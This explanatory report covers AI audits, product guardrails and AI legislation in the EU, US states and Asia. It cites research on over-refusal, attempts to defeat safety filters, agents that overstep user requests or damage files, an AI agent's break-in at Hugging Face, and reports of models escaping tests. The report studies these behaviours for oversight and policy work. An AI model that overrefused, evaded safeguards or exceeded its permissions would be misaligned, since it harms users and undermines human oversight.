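People outside a company can detect some problems with its system by comparing what goes in with what comes out. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes the flight-booking software that American Airlines supplied to other airlines in the 1980s. An audit found that the software put American's own flights at the top of the results, even when they were longer or more expensive. In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's photo-cropping tool favoured white faces, and the company later confirmed it.

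If a developer promises in its safety framework to test every model for dangerous abilities before its staff use it, an auditor checking that promise needs the test results, the dates and probably a conversation with the people who ran the tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that even the best outside assessments of AI companies lack features that are standard in more established industries, such as extensive use of non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest is an audit of a system over a limited time, and the highest is continuous checking that would still work if the company tried to deceive the auditor. These levels would help customers, who at present can't easily tell whether an assessment involved a week of testing or a year of close inspection.

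Anthropic has proposed a list of what an evaluator should get, which the Assembly committee's analysis reproduces. The list includes the unredacted version of the developer's latest risk report, the developer's most capable models and reasonable answers to questions. In a published review, the evaluator would say whether the redactions were justified and where it disagrees with the developer. Under Anthropic's proposal, the law would require these reviews, but the developer would still choose the evaluator.

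California's audit laws do not give auditors a right to this access. AB 1405 requires auditors to disclose any important gaps in the evidence or access they had, which makes it harder to pass off a shallow audit as a thorough one. But the report goes to the company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. SB 813 requires recognised verifiers to report to the state every year on their methods and sources of funding, but not on what they found at each company. A customer or journalist may therefore learn that a company passed an audit without learning what the auditor was not allowed to see.

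### What an audit can prove without an agreed standard

Financial auditors check a company's accounts against shared accounting rules. AI has many partial standards but no agreed set of tests and pass marks for whether a model is safe enough. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced standards. Legislators removed the commission from the bill on 24 August 2026, about two weeks before the governor signed the law. The Business Software Alliance welcomed the change, but complained that the law still gives "identified" standards weight in court without explaining who identifies them. It also argued that audit methods differ too much between systems and uses for the state to start recognising auditors.

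A dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend, shows how much the choice of standard can matter. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, partly because it wrongly labelled them high-risk more often than it did white defendants. The company behind the tool replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. A tool can meet that standard and still wrongly label one group high-risk more often than the other.

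For example, the tool might assess two groups of 1,000 defendants each. In group A, 500 people go on to reoffend, and in group B, 400 do. The tool flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Reoffend** | 500 | 400 |
| **Reoffenders flagged** | 300 | 240 |
| **All people flagged** | 500 | 400 |
| **Flagged but do not reoffend** | 200 | 160 |
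| **Share of non-reoffenders flagged** | 200 of 500 (40%) | 160 of 600 (27%) |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but someone in group A who will not reoffend is much more likely to get one. In general, if *b* is the share of a group that reoffends, *c* the share of reoffenders the tool flags and *a* the share of flags that are correct, then the share of non-reoffenders it flags is

*f* = *c* × (1 − *a*)/*a* × *b*/(1 − *b*)

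If *b* differs between two groups and the tool makes mistakes, *a*, *c* and *f* cannot all be the same for both groups. Two honest and competent auditors with full access to the same tool could therefore disagree on whether it passes. Someone has to decide which kind of error matters more, but auditors have no special authority to settle that question of fairness.

An audit can still prove narrower claims, such as that a company ran the tests it promised or that a model stayed below a stated error rate on a stated set of cases. Those findings are useful if the report describes the test. If a certificate only calls the system "safe", a court or a customer would not know what the auditor tested.

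### How the three kinds of check compare

| | Government testing | Compulsory demands | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Public models, plus whatever a developer agrees to share | Documents and answers; the EU can also demand access to the model | Whatever the company grants |
| **Independence** | Not paid by the company, but depends on its goodwill for early access | Strong, though governments have interests of their own | Weaker if the company chooses and pays |
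| **Speed** | Days to weeks, sometimes before release | Often a year or more | Depends on the contract and the depth of the audit |
| **Power to act** | Can advise and publish | Fines and court orders; the EU can restrict or withdraw a model | Can report problems to the company |

Government testing is the best of these for quickly finding out whether a model has a dangerous ability. It would have helped little with the hospital software that favoured White patients, because the evidence was in patients' records and the harm was not the sort of catastrophe these institutes look for. An auditor with the scores and the records could have found the problem, if the hospital or the manufacturer had asked for an audit. A regulator could have demanded the same data, but would first have needed a reason to suspect something.

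The checks would work better together. For example, a regulator could use a test result to decide which documents to ask for, and an auditor could check whether the company had made the changes it promised. The EU AI Office can already do much of this on its own, because it can ask questions, bring in experts to test a model and order changes. It will need enough skilled staff to recognise a poor answer, and it has to compete for those people with the companies it checks.

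## What guardrails can be built into an AI product, and how well do they work?

Developers can train a model to decline some requests, filter its inputs and outputs, restrict what an agent may do, or require a person to approve its actions. They can also check users' ages, label generated content and release a model in stages. These guardrails work best when a single request or action reveals the harm. All of them also hinder some harmless use, so judging a guardrail requires knowing both how often it fails and how often it blocks something it shouldn't.

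### Training a model to decline

During training, a developer can reward a model for refusing certain requests, such as help with building a weapon, and for answering others. The model learns from examples rather than from a list of banned questions, so it can refuse a dangerous request that nobody anticipated. It can also refuse a harmless request that sounds dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, an error researchers call over-refusal.

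More cautious models also tend to refuse more harmless requests, a problem known as over-refusal. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a comparison of 32 models in which the correlation between safety score and over-refusal rate was 0.89. Current models nonetheless handle the simple cases well. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) ran six of them on 7,664 prompts from public collections and found that they rarely failed the older over-refusal tests.

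Guardrails are harder to get right for specialist work. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Each set kept the task the same but changed the protein's source: a healthy human, a serious pathogen, or a toxin or organism under strict controls. In May 2026 they put all 141 requests to 19 models, five times each. The models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. A third of the requests were benign, so the model that refused most often must have refused more than 80% of the benign ones.

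A model can have a low refusal rate because it answers requests it should refuse. The researchers also wrote 15 requests that any model ought to refuse. Seven models refused every time, but Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only once in 75 attempts. The researchers measured how well each model separated risky requests from benign ones by subtracting the share of benign requests it refused from the share of the riskiest ones it refused. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, although it ranked seventh for how often it refused. The riskiest requests in the main test still had a legitimate research purpose, so a model that answered them was not necessarily wrong.

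### Filters on requests and answers

A filter, also called a classifier, is a separate and usually smaller AI system that reads the request, the answer or both, and can block the exchange. Developers use filters mainly against deliberate misuse, and can update them without retraining the main model. In *RefusalBench*, the Anthropic models' refusals of the 15 clearly harmful requests came from such filters. Users often can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or a filter.

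Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares two versions of its filters. In the company's tests, the first version cut the success rate of attempts to get around Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised the refusal rate for harmless questions by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The second version screens every exchange with a lightweight check and sends suspicious ones to a stronger filter. During a month of real use with Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 0.05% of harmless questions. Testers made 198,000 attempts to defeat it and found one high-risk vulnerability. All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product, and real attackers may try things that hired testers did not.

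An average can also hide a field in which the filter blocks nearly everything. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. An update in August reduced these diversions by about 85% in the company's tests, which helped people asking about symptoms or lab results. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional drug research.

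### Why most flags are wrong

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate filter flags mostly harmless ones. Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest would flag 950 harmful requests and 49,995 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged requests would be harmful.

In general, if *b* is the share of requests that are harmful, *s* the share of those the filter catches and *f* the share of harmless requests it flags, the share of flags that are right is

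*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

If 1% of requests were harmful instead of 0.01%, about 66% of the same filter's flags would be correct. A test set in which half the prompts are harmful therefore makes a filter's flags look far more reliable than they will be in use.

A second check that looks only at flagged requests helps because nearly 2% of them are harmful, a much higher share than among all requests. Suppose this check confirms 90% of the harmful requests it sees and clears 98% of the harmless ones.

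| | First check only | With a second check |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful requests blocked** | 950 | 855 |
| **Harmful requests missed** | 50 | 145 |
| **Harmless requests blocked** | 49,995 | about 1,000 |
| **Share of blocks that are right** | 1.9% | 46% |

The second check spares about 49,000 people a wrongful refusal, but nearly triples the number of harmful requests that get through. A developer can catch some of these by making the first check more sensitive, because a false alarm there now triggers the second check instead of a refusal.

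Anthropic measured the same trade-off in auto mode, a feature of its coding agent Claude Code that checks the agent's actions before they run. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the check's first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second stage cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The miss rates are rough because they rest on only 52 real cases.

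How accurate a filter needs to be depends on what happens after it flags something. If it blocks an agent's harmless action, the agent can usually try another way. A filter whose flags are right 2% of the time may be tolerable if a flag only sends the user to a weaker model, but not if it closes an account or alerts the police.

### Limits on what an agent may do

Permission limits are meant to stop agents from going beyond their task. A developer can run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it cannot reach other files or networks. The developer can also let the agent read files but not delete them, or cap how much it spends. These limits are more dependable than training because they do not rely on the model to judge its own actions. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the internet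 breaks the isolation.

A rule also works only if the software can recognise the actions it covers. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) built software that sorts an agent's tools by what they can do, so that a user can say "never delete anything" once and have the rule apply everywhere. When Yan simulated such bans, the software let through 14% of the tools it should have stopped and stopped 4% that it should have allowed. Some tools' descriptions did not make their effects clear.

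These limits protect people only while the system's operator wants them to. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 ways of controlling deployed AI systems, including filters, permissions, sandboxes and off-switches. The basic technology for 15 of them was already in commercial products, but the paper judged none adequate against a state that ran a model itself and wanted to evade control. People who retrain a model can also remove its built-in safeguards. Controls on the platform that hosts the model may survive, but open-weight models running on private computers may have no such platform.

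### Does human approval work or become routine?

Many agents ask the user for approval before taking a consequential step. The user knows the purpose of the task, so this should catch an agent that misunderstood it, but an agent may ask dozens or hundreds of times a day.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most requests are for safe commands, so the high rate does not prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, which suggests that they read plans more closely. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust.

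Some users stop reviewing what an agent asks to do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, including some of the same 80, the approval request showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files.

The largest experiment had a similar result. Anthropic had an outside firm hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose and may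 have paid less attention than usual. Anthropic was also arguing for a change to its own product.

People did better in two smaller studies. Yan asked 113 Americans from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through 18 actions in a simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. Another group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and their block rate was about 20 percentage points lower. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they approved two thirds of the actions that overstepped. Not every approval was necessarily a mistake, since some people may have been glad that the agent called the airport to confirm their flight.

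The other study shows that people approve fewer unsafe actions when an agent's request for approval gives them more information. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe actions, such as sending an approved auditor a file that the agent had earlier filled with data the user wanted kept private. Volunteers approved 55% of unsafe actions with an ordinary request, 32.5% with a full log of the agent's steps, and 24.2% with a plain statement of the combined consequence. The difference between the last two could be due to chance. Compared with the ordinary request, the plain statement also doubled the time per decision to about 33 seconds and raised wrongful refusals of safe actions from 8.3% to 14.2%.

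The results probably differ partly because danger appeared at different rates. It came up in half of the decisions in Hossain's study, seven of 18 in Yan's, and one request per session in Anthropic's experiment. Real work is closest to Anthropic's experiment in this respect, which favours asking rarely, about actions that are hard to undo, and saying what will happen.

Automatic checks cannot fully replace human review. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of auto mode, used cases where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the check missed 81% of the dangerous actions across 128 such scenarios, partly because it did not examine every kind of action. The 89% success rate came from plainly dangerous commands, so it is weak evidence of how well the check handles ambiguous ones.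 Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Age checks and crisis referral

Age checks are meant to keep children away from material or conversations that could harm them. A service can ask for a birth date, demand proof or estimate age from behaviour. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026) announced age estimation for ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT* lists signals such as the times of day someone is active, how long the account has existed and the age the user gave. Accounts that seem to belong to a minor lose access to content including sexual roleplay, graphic violence and depictions of self-harm.

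ChatGPT's prediction of a user's age can change, so an adult who has used it normally for years may end up with the teenage version. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that adults can have the restrictions lifted by verifying their age. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring*, which covers adults stuck in teen mode, reports that this may mean giving an outside company a selfie video or an official ID. If a check wrongly flagged 1% of 500 million adults, 5 million people would have to prove their age or accept the restrictions. The opposite mistake is harder to spot, because a 15-year-old mistaken for an adult has little reason to complain. Judging an age check therefore requires both error rates, measured on people whose age is known.

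Crisis referral deals with users who may be about to hurt themselves. When the system detects signs of this, the chatbot gives a helpline number and encourages the person to contact someone they trust. Some companies also have staff review the conversation and, in rare cases, call the emergency services. OpenAI's own tests of ChatGPT in such conversations evaluate only the text of its answers, so they can't show whether anyone called the helpline or whether it helped.

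### Labels and watermarks

Labels and watermarks address deception by showing that AI produced a picture, recording or text. A label can be visible, like the small ghost icon that *AI Watermarking* (2026) describes on Snapchat's AI images, or it can be in the file's metadata, the information stored alongside the content. A watermark is part of the content. To watermark text, the model slightly favours certain words according to a secret pattern, and a detector later looks for that pattern.

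*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found that only 38% had adequate watermarking and only 8% adequately labelled deepfakes.

*Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) tested the kind of text watermark that Google uses, called SynthID. The watermark changed the quality of prose no more than rerunning the model with a different random seed did. On computer code, it lowered one model's correctness by up to three percentage points, and the detector did little better than guessing. A likely explanation is that code leaves a model few equally good choices for the next word, so there is less room for a pattern. The study also finds that outsiders cannot verify some of the companies' claims unless the companies cooperate or new standards are created.

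Metadata labels are good evidence that content is AI-generated, but they are easily lost or removed, so a missing label is weak evidence either way. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that a missing label would be grounds for suspicion only if nearly all genuine content carried one too. Labels also don't help someone whose face appears in a humiliating fake that everyone knows is fake.

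### Staged release and withdrawal

A developer can give a new model to a small group first and widen access if nothing goes wrong. This limits exposure while real users try things that testers did not. If 1% of a chatbot's 700 million weekly users get the new version, a failure that affects one user in a million each week should show up about seven times in the first week. Staged release works only if someone notices the failures and the developer can withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with a GPT-4o update that flattered users.

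Anthropic used both restricted access and stronger safeguards in June 2026. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of partners for defending computer systems. It released Fable 5, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, to the public on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that on 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model, after Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

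The suspension showed that a company can withdraw a widely used model almost at once. It is less clear whether it prevented any harm, because Anthropic says that several weaker models that stayed available could find the same software flaws. Before the relaunch, Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

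### Harms that build up slowly

Filters do little against dependence or flattery because there is often no harmful message to catch. Someone who asks a chatbot for reassurance every night for a year may receive hundreds of kind and sensible answers. The harm, if any, is that they have stopped ringing their friends. A filter that judges one exchange at a time cannot detect this, and a stricter setting would only block ordinary, kind replies.

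Developers can track such harms over time. Before each release, they can test how often the model agrees with a false claim, including late in a long conversation. They can also grade samples of real use. Anthropic did this for Claude Code in May and June 2026, using only sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. It scored how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the graded sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. People mostly chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic would need a random sample to find harms that its safety systems do not look for.

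Even a random sample cannot show whether the product caused the harm, because people who are already lonely may use chatbots more. A developer can find out by giving two randomly chosen groups different versions and following both for several months. The groups must be large when the harm is rare. Suppose the share of users with signs of heightened emotional attachment rose from 0.15%, OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT, to 0.20%. A study would need about 110,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level. A company with hundreds of millions of users can easily run such a study, but outside researchers rarely can without its help.

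## Which guardrails do governments write into law?

A law can ban a use of AI, set conditions that developers must meet before release, or impose duties on systems in use. It can also let officials shut a system down in an emergency, or make someone pay for harm. Most countries combine several of these. The EU has the widest range, while the United States has no general federal AI statute and leaves much of the regulation to its states.

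| Legal guardrail | What the government must know | Example, as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ban** | Which uses do so much harm that nobody should have them, and how to recognise one | EU ban on "nudification" apps, in force since 2 December |
| **Condition before release** | Which test predicts harm, and what result is good enough | MONITOR Act, a US Senate bill to license advanced models |
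| **Duty in use** | What information or human check would prevent harm, and whether the company provides it | EU duty to tell people they are dealing with AI, in force since August |
| **Emergency power** | That something dangerous is happening now, and who can stop it | AI Emergency Button Act, a US Senate bill blocked in September |
| **Liability** | What caused the harm, and who was responsible | EU Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December |

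Conditions that must be met before release require the most foresight, because someone has to choose a test and a pass mark before the public has used the system. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Such a licence could keep a dangerous hacking tool off the market, since testers know how to measure hacking ability. It would probably not have stopped the flattering version of GPT-4o, which did well on the standard tests of the time. The case for licensing is strongest when a release cannot be undone, as when a developer publishes a model's weights.

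An emergency power requires officials to predict less, but they need information very quickly. They also have to know who can stop the system, and nobody can if copies of the model are running on private computers. Even when a shutdown is possible, it could do harm if hospitals or banks depend on the model.

### The EU's tiers of risk

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and has taken effect in stages. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes that the Act applies to companies worldwide if they put AI systems on the EU market. The Act sorts those systems into four tiers, mainly by what they are for.

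The top tier is a list of banned practices, most of them illegal since February 2025. One is social scoring, in which an organisation treats people badly because of a score based on unrelated behaviour. Another is using software to infer the emotions of employees or pupils, except for medical or safety reasons. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The next category is high-risk systems. Some are safety components of products that already need outside approval, such as medical devices. Others help decide who gets a job, a loan, a university place or asylum. Before selling a high-risk system, a developer must look for risks and reduce them, examine its data for bias, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The developer must also have the system assessed against the Act's requirements, but for most of the decision-making systems it does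 this assessment itself.

The high-risk duties address several of the mechanisms that make well-meant systems harmful. Software like the American hospital's would probably count as high-risk if a European public health service used it to decide who qualified for care. Its developer would have to check for bias, and a good check would compare predicted cost with actual illness. Deployers also have duties. An employer that uses AI to score job applicants must have people with suitable training and authority oversee it, so it could not make the training optional, as the fictional Sarah's employer did.

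The third tier covers systems that might deceive people. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell users they are dealing with AI and deepfakes have had to be labelled, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). AI-generated content must also carry marks that software can read. All other systems, such as spam filters, fall into the bottom tier and face almost no new requirements.

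Sorting AI systems by purpose works poorly for those with no single purpose. A general chatbot is not classed as high-risk just because lonely people confide in it, so its provider's main duty to them is to disclose that it is a machine. The Act partly fills this gap with separate rules for general-purpose models. Developers whose models pose systemic risk must test for that risk and reduce it, whatever products use the model.

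### What the Digital Omnibus postponed, and what it banned

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days before that date. The law moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the decision-making systems, a delay of 16 months, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already need approval.

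The European Commission's reason for the changes was competitiveness. Its *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) says they will make the Act easier for businesses to implement while keeping its benefits for safety and fundamental rights. The technical standards that would tell developers how to comply were also late. Michael McNamara, one of two members who steered the changes through the European Parliament, said in its press release *AI Act* that the aim was legal certainty. It is reasonable not to fine a company for failing to meet an unfinished standard. But a job applicant rejected by a biased tool in 2027 will have to rely on older discrimination law, and will probably not know that the tool was biased.

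Some of the amendments strengthened the Act. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus gives the AI Office a larger role in enforcement and makes it easier to process personal data to detect bias. A company that is not allowed to record people's ethnicity cannot easily find out whether its software treats ethnic groups differently. The American researchers found the problem in the hospital's software only because they knew each patient's race.

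The Omnibus also banned AI "nudifier" apps, which make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Outrage over such images produced by Elon Musk's chatbot Grok early in 2026 led to the ban, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and also covers child sexual abuse material.

The ban has several parts because it covers both apps sold for undressing people in photographs, which are easy to recognise, and general chatbots such as Grok, which have many ordinary uses. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), companies may not sell an AI system made to produce such images or one that lacks reasonable safety measures to prevent them, and people may not use AI systems to produce them. The safety requirement will be the hardest part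 to enforce, because a regulator must decide how often a filter can fail and still count as reasonable.

### California's duty to publish a plan and follow it

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law does not require approval before release. The California Legislative Analyst's Office says the framework must describe how the company governs itself, uses recognised risk-management standards, and identifies, assesses and reduces major risks. The company must review the framework every year, and if it makes important changes, it must publish them within 30 days and explain why. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it releases the model.

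Legislators needed little technical knowledge to write this law because each company decides which level of risk is too high. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own plan, which turns a voluntary commitment into a binding rule.

The law can favor developers that make vague promises. Suppose one developer promises to have outsiders test every model for two weeks, and another promises "appropriate testing". If both skip the outside tests to meet a launch date, only the first has clearly broken the law. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry.

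### State laws on companion chatbots

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that, with no federal statute, states have concentrated on narrower subjects such as chatbots and automated decisions. New York's companion chatbot law, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person.

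California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, also requires operators to have and publish a crisis procedure. If an operator knows that a user is a child, it must suggest a break every three hours and take steps to prevent sexually explicit material. Anyone injured because an operator broke the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

These laws address harms that people report, but some of their remedies fit those harms better than others. Reminding someone that a chatbot is a machine corrects a false belief, but many people who become attached to a chatbot already know what it is. The crisis procedure is more relevant to someone in danger. The extra protection for children depends on what the operator knows, which gives the operator a reason not to ask users their age. A company that uses age estimation and predicts that a user is 15 will struggle to claim it didn't know the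 user was a child.

From July 2027, operators in California must also report how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous year. The state will learn little from the count unless it knows how many people use each operator's service.

### South Korea, Japan and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Like the EU's AI Act, it requires risk management and human oversight for AI used in sensitive fields such as health, hiring and lending. Companies must also tell people when they are using generative AI and label its output. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations have extra safety duties. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year. A large company could easily pay that fine instead of complying, so enforcement depends heavily on the ministry's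 power to order changes.

Japan relies more on persuasion. Its AI Promotion Act, passed in May 2025, asks companies to cooperate with government policy but contains no penalties. The government can investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights, and then give advice. Japan worried about falling behind in AI and believed its existing laws already covered many of the harms. The government does not have to define a safe system in advance, but it has little leverage over a company that ignores its advice unless the company has broken an older law.

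China relies much more on checks before release. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. To pass under a 2024 technical standard, a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Measuring both kinds of error is good practice, but the forbidden material includes political speech the government dislikes, so a high score reflects compliance with censorship as well as safety.

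China also regulates systems in use. Since September 2025, it has required both visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content. In December 2025, its internet regulator proposed rules for chatbots that imitate people, including a requirement to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

### Why Australia dropped its ten guardrails

In September 2024, the Australian government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings and for general-purpose models. Companies would have had to make someone accountable for compliance, manage risks, test systems before and after release, and allow people to intervene. They would also have had to tell people about AI decisions, let them challenge the results, keep records and show that they had met the requirements.

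At the same time, the government published a voluntary standard with nearly the same list so companies could start early. The mandatory version never became law. In August 2025, the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing it until officials had checked existing laws for gaps. The commission estimated that AI could add A$116 billion to the economy over ten years, and warned that badly designed rules could discourage investment. In December 2025, the government's National AI Plan left out the mandatory guardrails and relied on existing laws, sector regulators and a new AI Safety Institute.

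Australia already bans unsafe products, misleading advertising and discrimination in hiring, whether or not a company uses AI. A second set of rules could duplicate these laws and be expensive for small firms. But a ban on discrimination works only if someone notices the discrimination, and the proposed testing and record-keeping would have given rejected applicants the evidence they need to use the existing law. The economic estimate covers the value of AI as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the ten guardrails would have reduced that value.

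### Who pays afterwards

Liability rules can reach harms that no legislator foresaw, and the threat of paying damages gives companies a reason to prevent them. If a company cares only about money, it will take a precaution when the cost *c* is less than what it expects to save:

*c* < *w* × *d* × min(*H*, *A*)

Here *d* is how much the precaution lowers the chance of an accident, *H* is the harm the accident would do, *A* is the most the company could pay, and *w* is the chance that victims sue and win.

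Suppose a precaution costs $20 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident from 2% to 1%. It is well worth taking because it prevents $100 million of expected harm. But a company with $1 billion in assets can lose only $1 billion, so it expects to save just $10 million, even if victims are certain to win. Liability alone is therefore a weak protection against catastrophe. It is also weak when *w* is close to zero, as it was for hospital patients who did not know that software had passed them over.

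The EU's new Product Liability Directive raises *w*. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, but not discrimination. The European Commission had proposed a second directive to help people sue over AI when someone was at fault, but withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

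American courts mostly apply older law. Duball reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said it was unclear which laws apply to harm from chatbots. OpenAI faces a class action under California's computer fraud law over the Hugging Face break-in. That law is aimed at people who knowingly enter a computer system without permission, so the court may have to decide whose knowledge counts when an AI agent does it. Since January 2026, a California statute has barred companies from arguing in their defence that their AI acted autonomously.

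### What California wants to add

On 18 November 2026, California published recommendations that would go well beyond SB 53. The Governor of California lists four main changes:

- The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI developers, instead of letting each company write its own.
- Independent bodies would test and verify models during training, development and deployment.
- Companies would have to prepare verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
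- The state could cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

California bases its argument on dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. Officials also fear that people could lose track of what AI is doing once it builds its own successors. Governor Gavin Newsom says that leaving regulation to companies allows "the fox to guard the henhouse".

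This is a considerable change of position from 2024, when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. He argued that a law based on a model's size could give the public a false sense of security. He leaves office in January 2027, so the legislature and a new governor will decide whether to act on the recommendations.

Baseline standards would solve the problem of vague promises, but the state would have to decide what is safe enough, which SB 53 was written to avoid. The cap on automated research would be even harder to implement, because that research happens inside a company, often long before any release. Officials would need continuous access to know whether a company had passed the limit. A company might also move the research to another state or country. A cap set too low would also slow work on safety and medicine.

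### Why the United States has no federal statute

Congress has considered several kinds of guardrail but has not passed a general law. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists three proposals from mid-September: emergency powers from Kennedy, a ban on superintelligence from Bernie Sanders and a safety bill from Josh Hawley. Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, but the attempt failed, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

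On 29 September Mark Warner, a Democrat, tried the same procedure for the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would have made safety reviews mandatory. Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). A single objection stops a bill under this procedure, so neither failure shows how many senators were opposed.

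Cruz had been negotiating a safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and told Everett and Gold that he was frustrated by the lack of agreement (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Earlier that month, senators had discussed a "duty of care" that would have let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Deccan Chronicle, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models, but it would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). That would give companies a single set of rules, but states such as California could lose existing protections.

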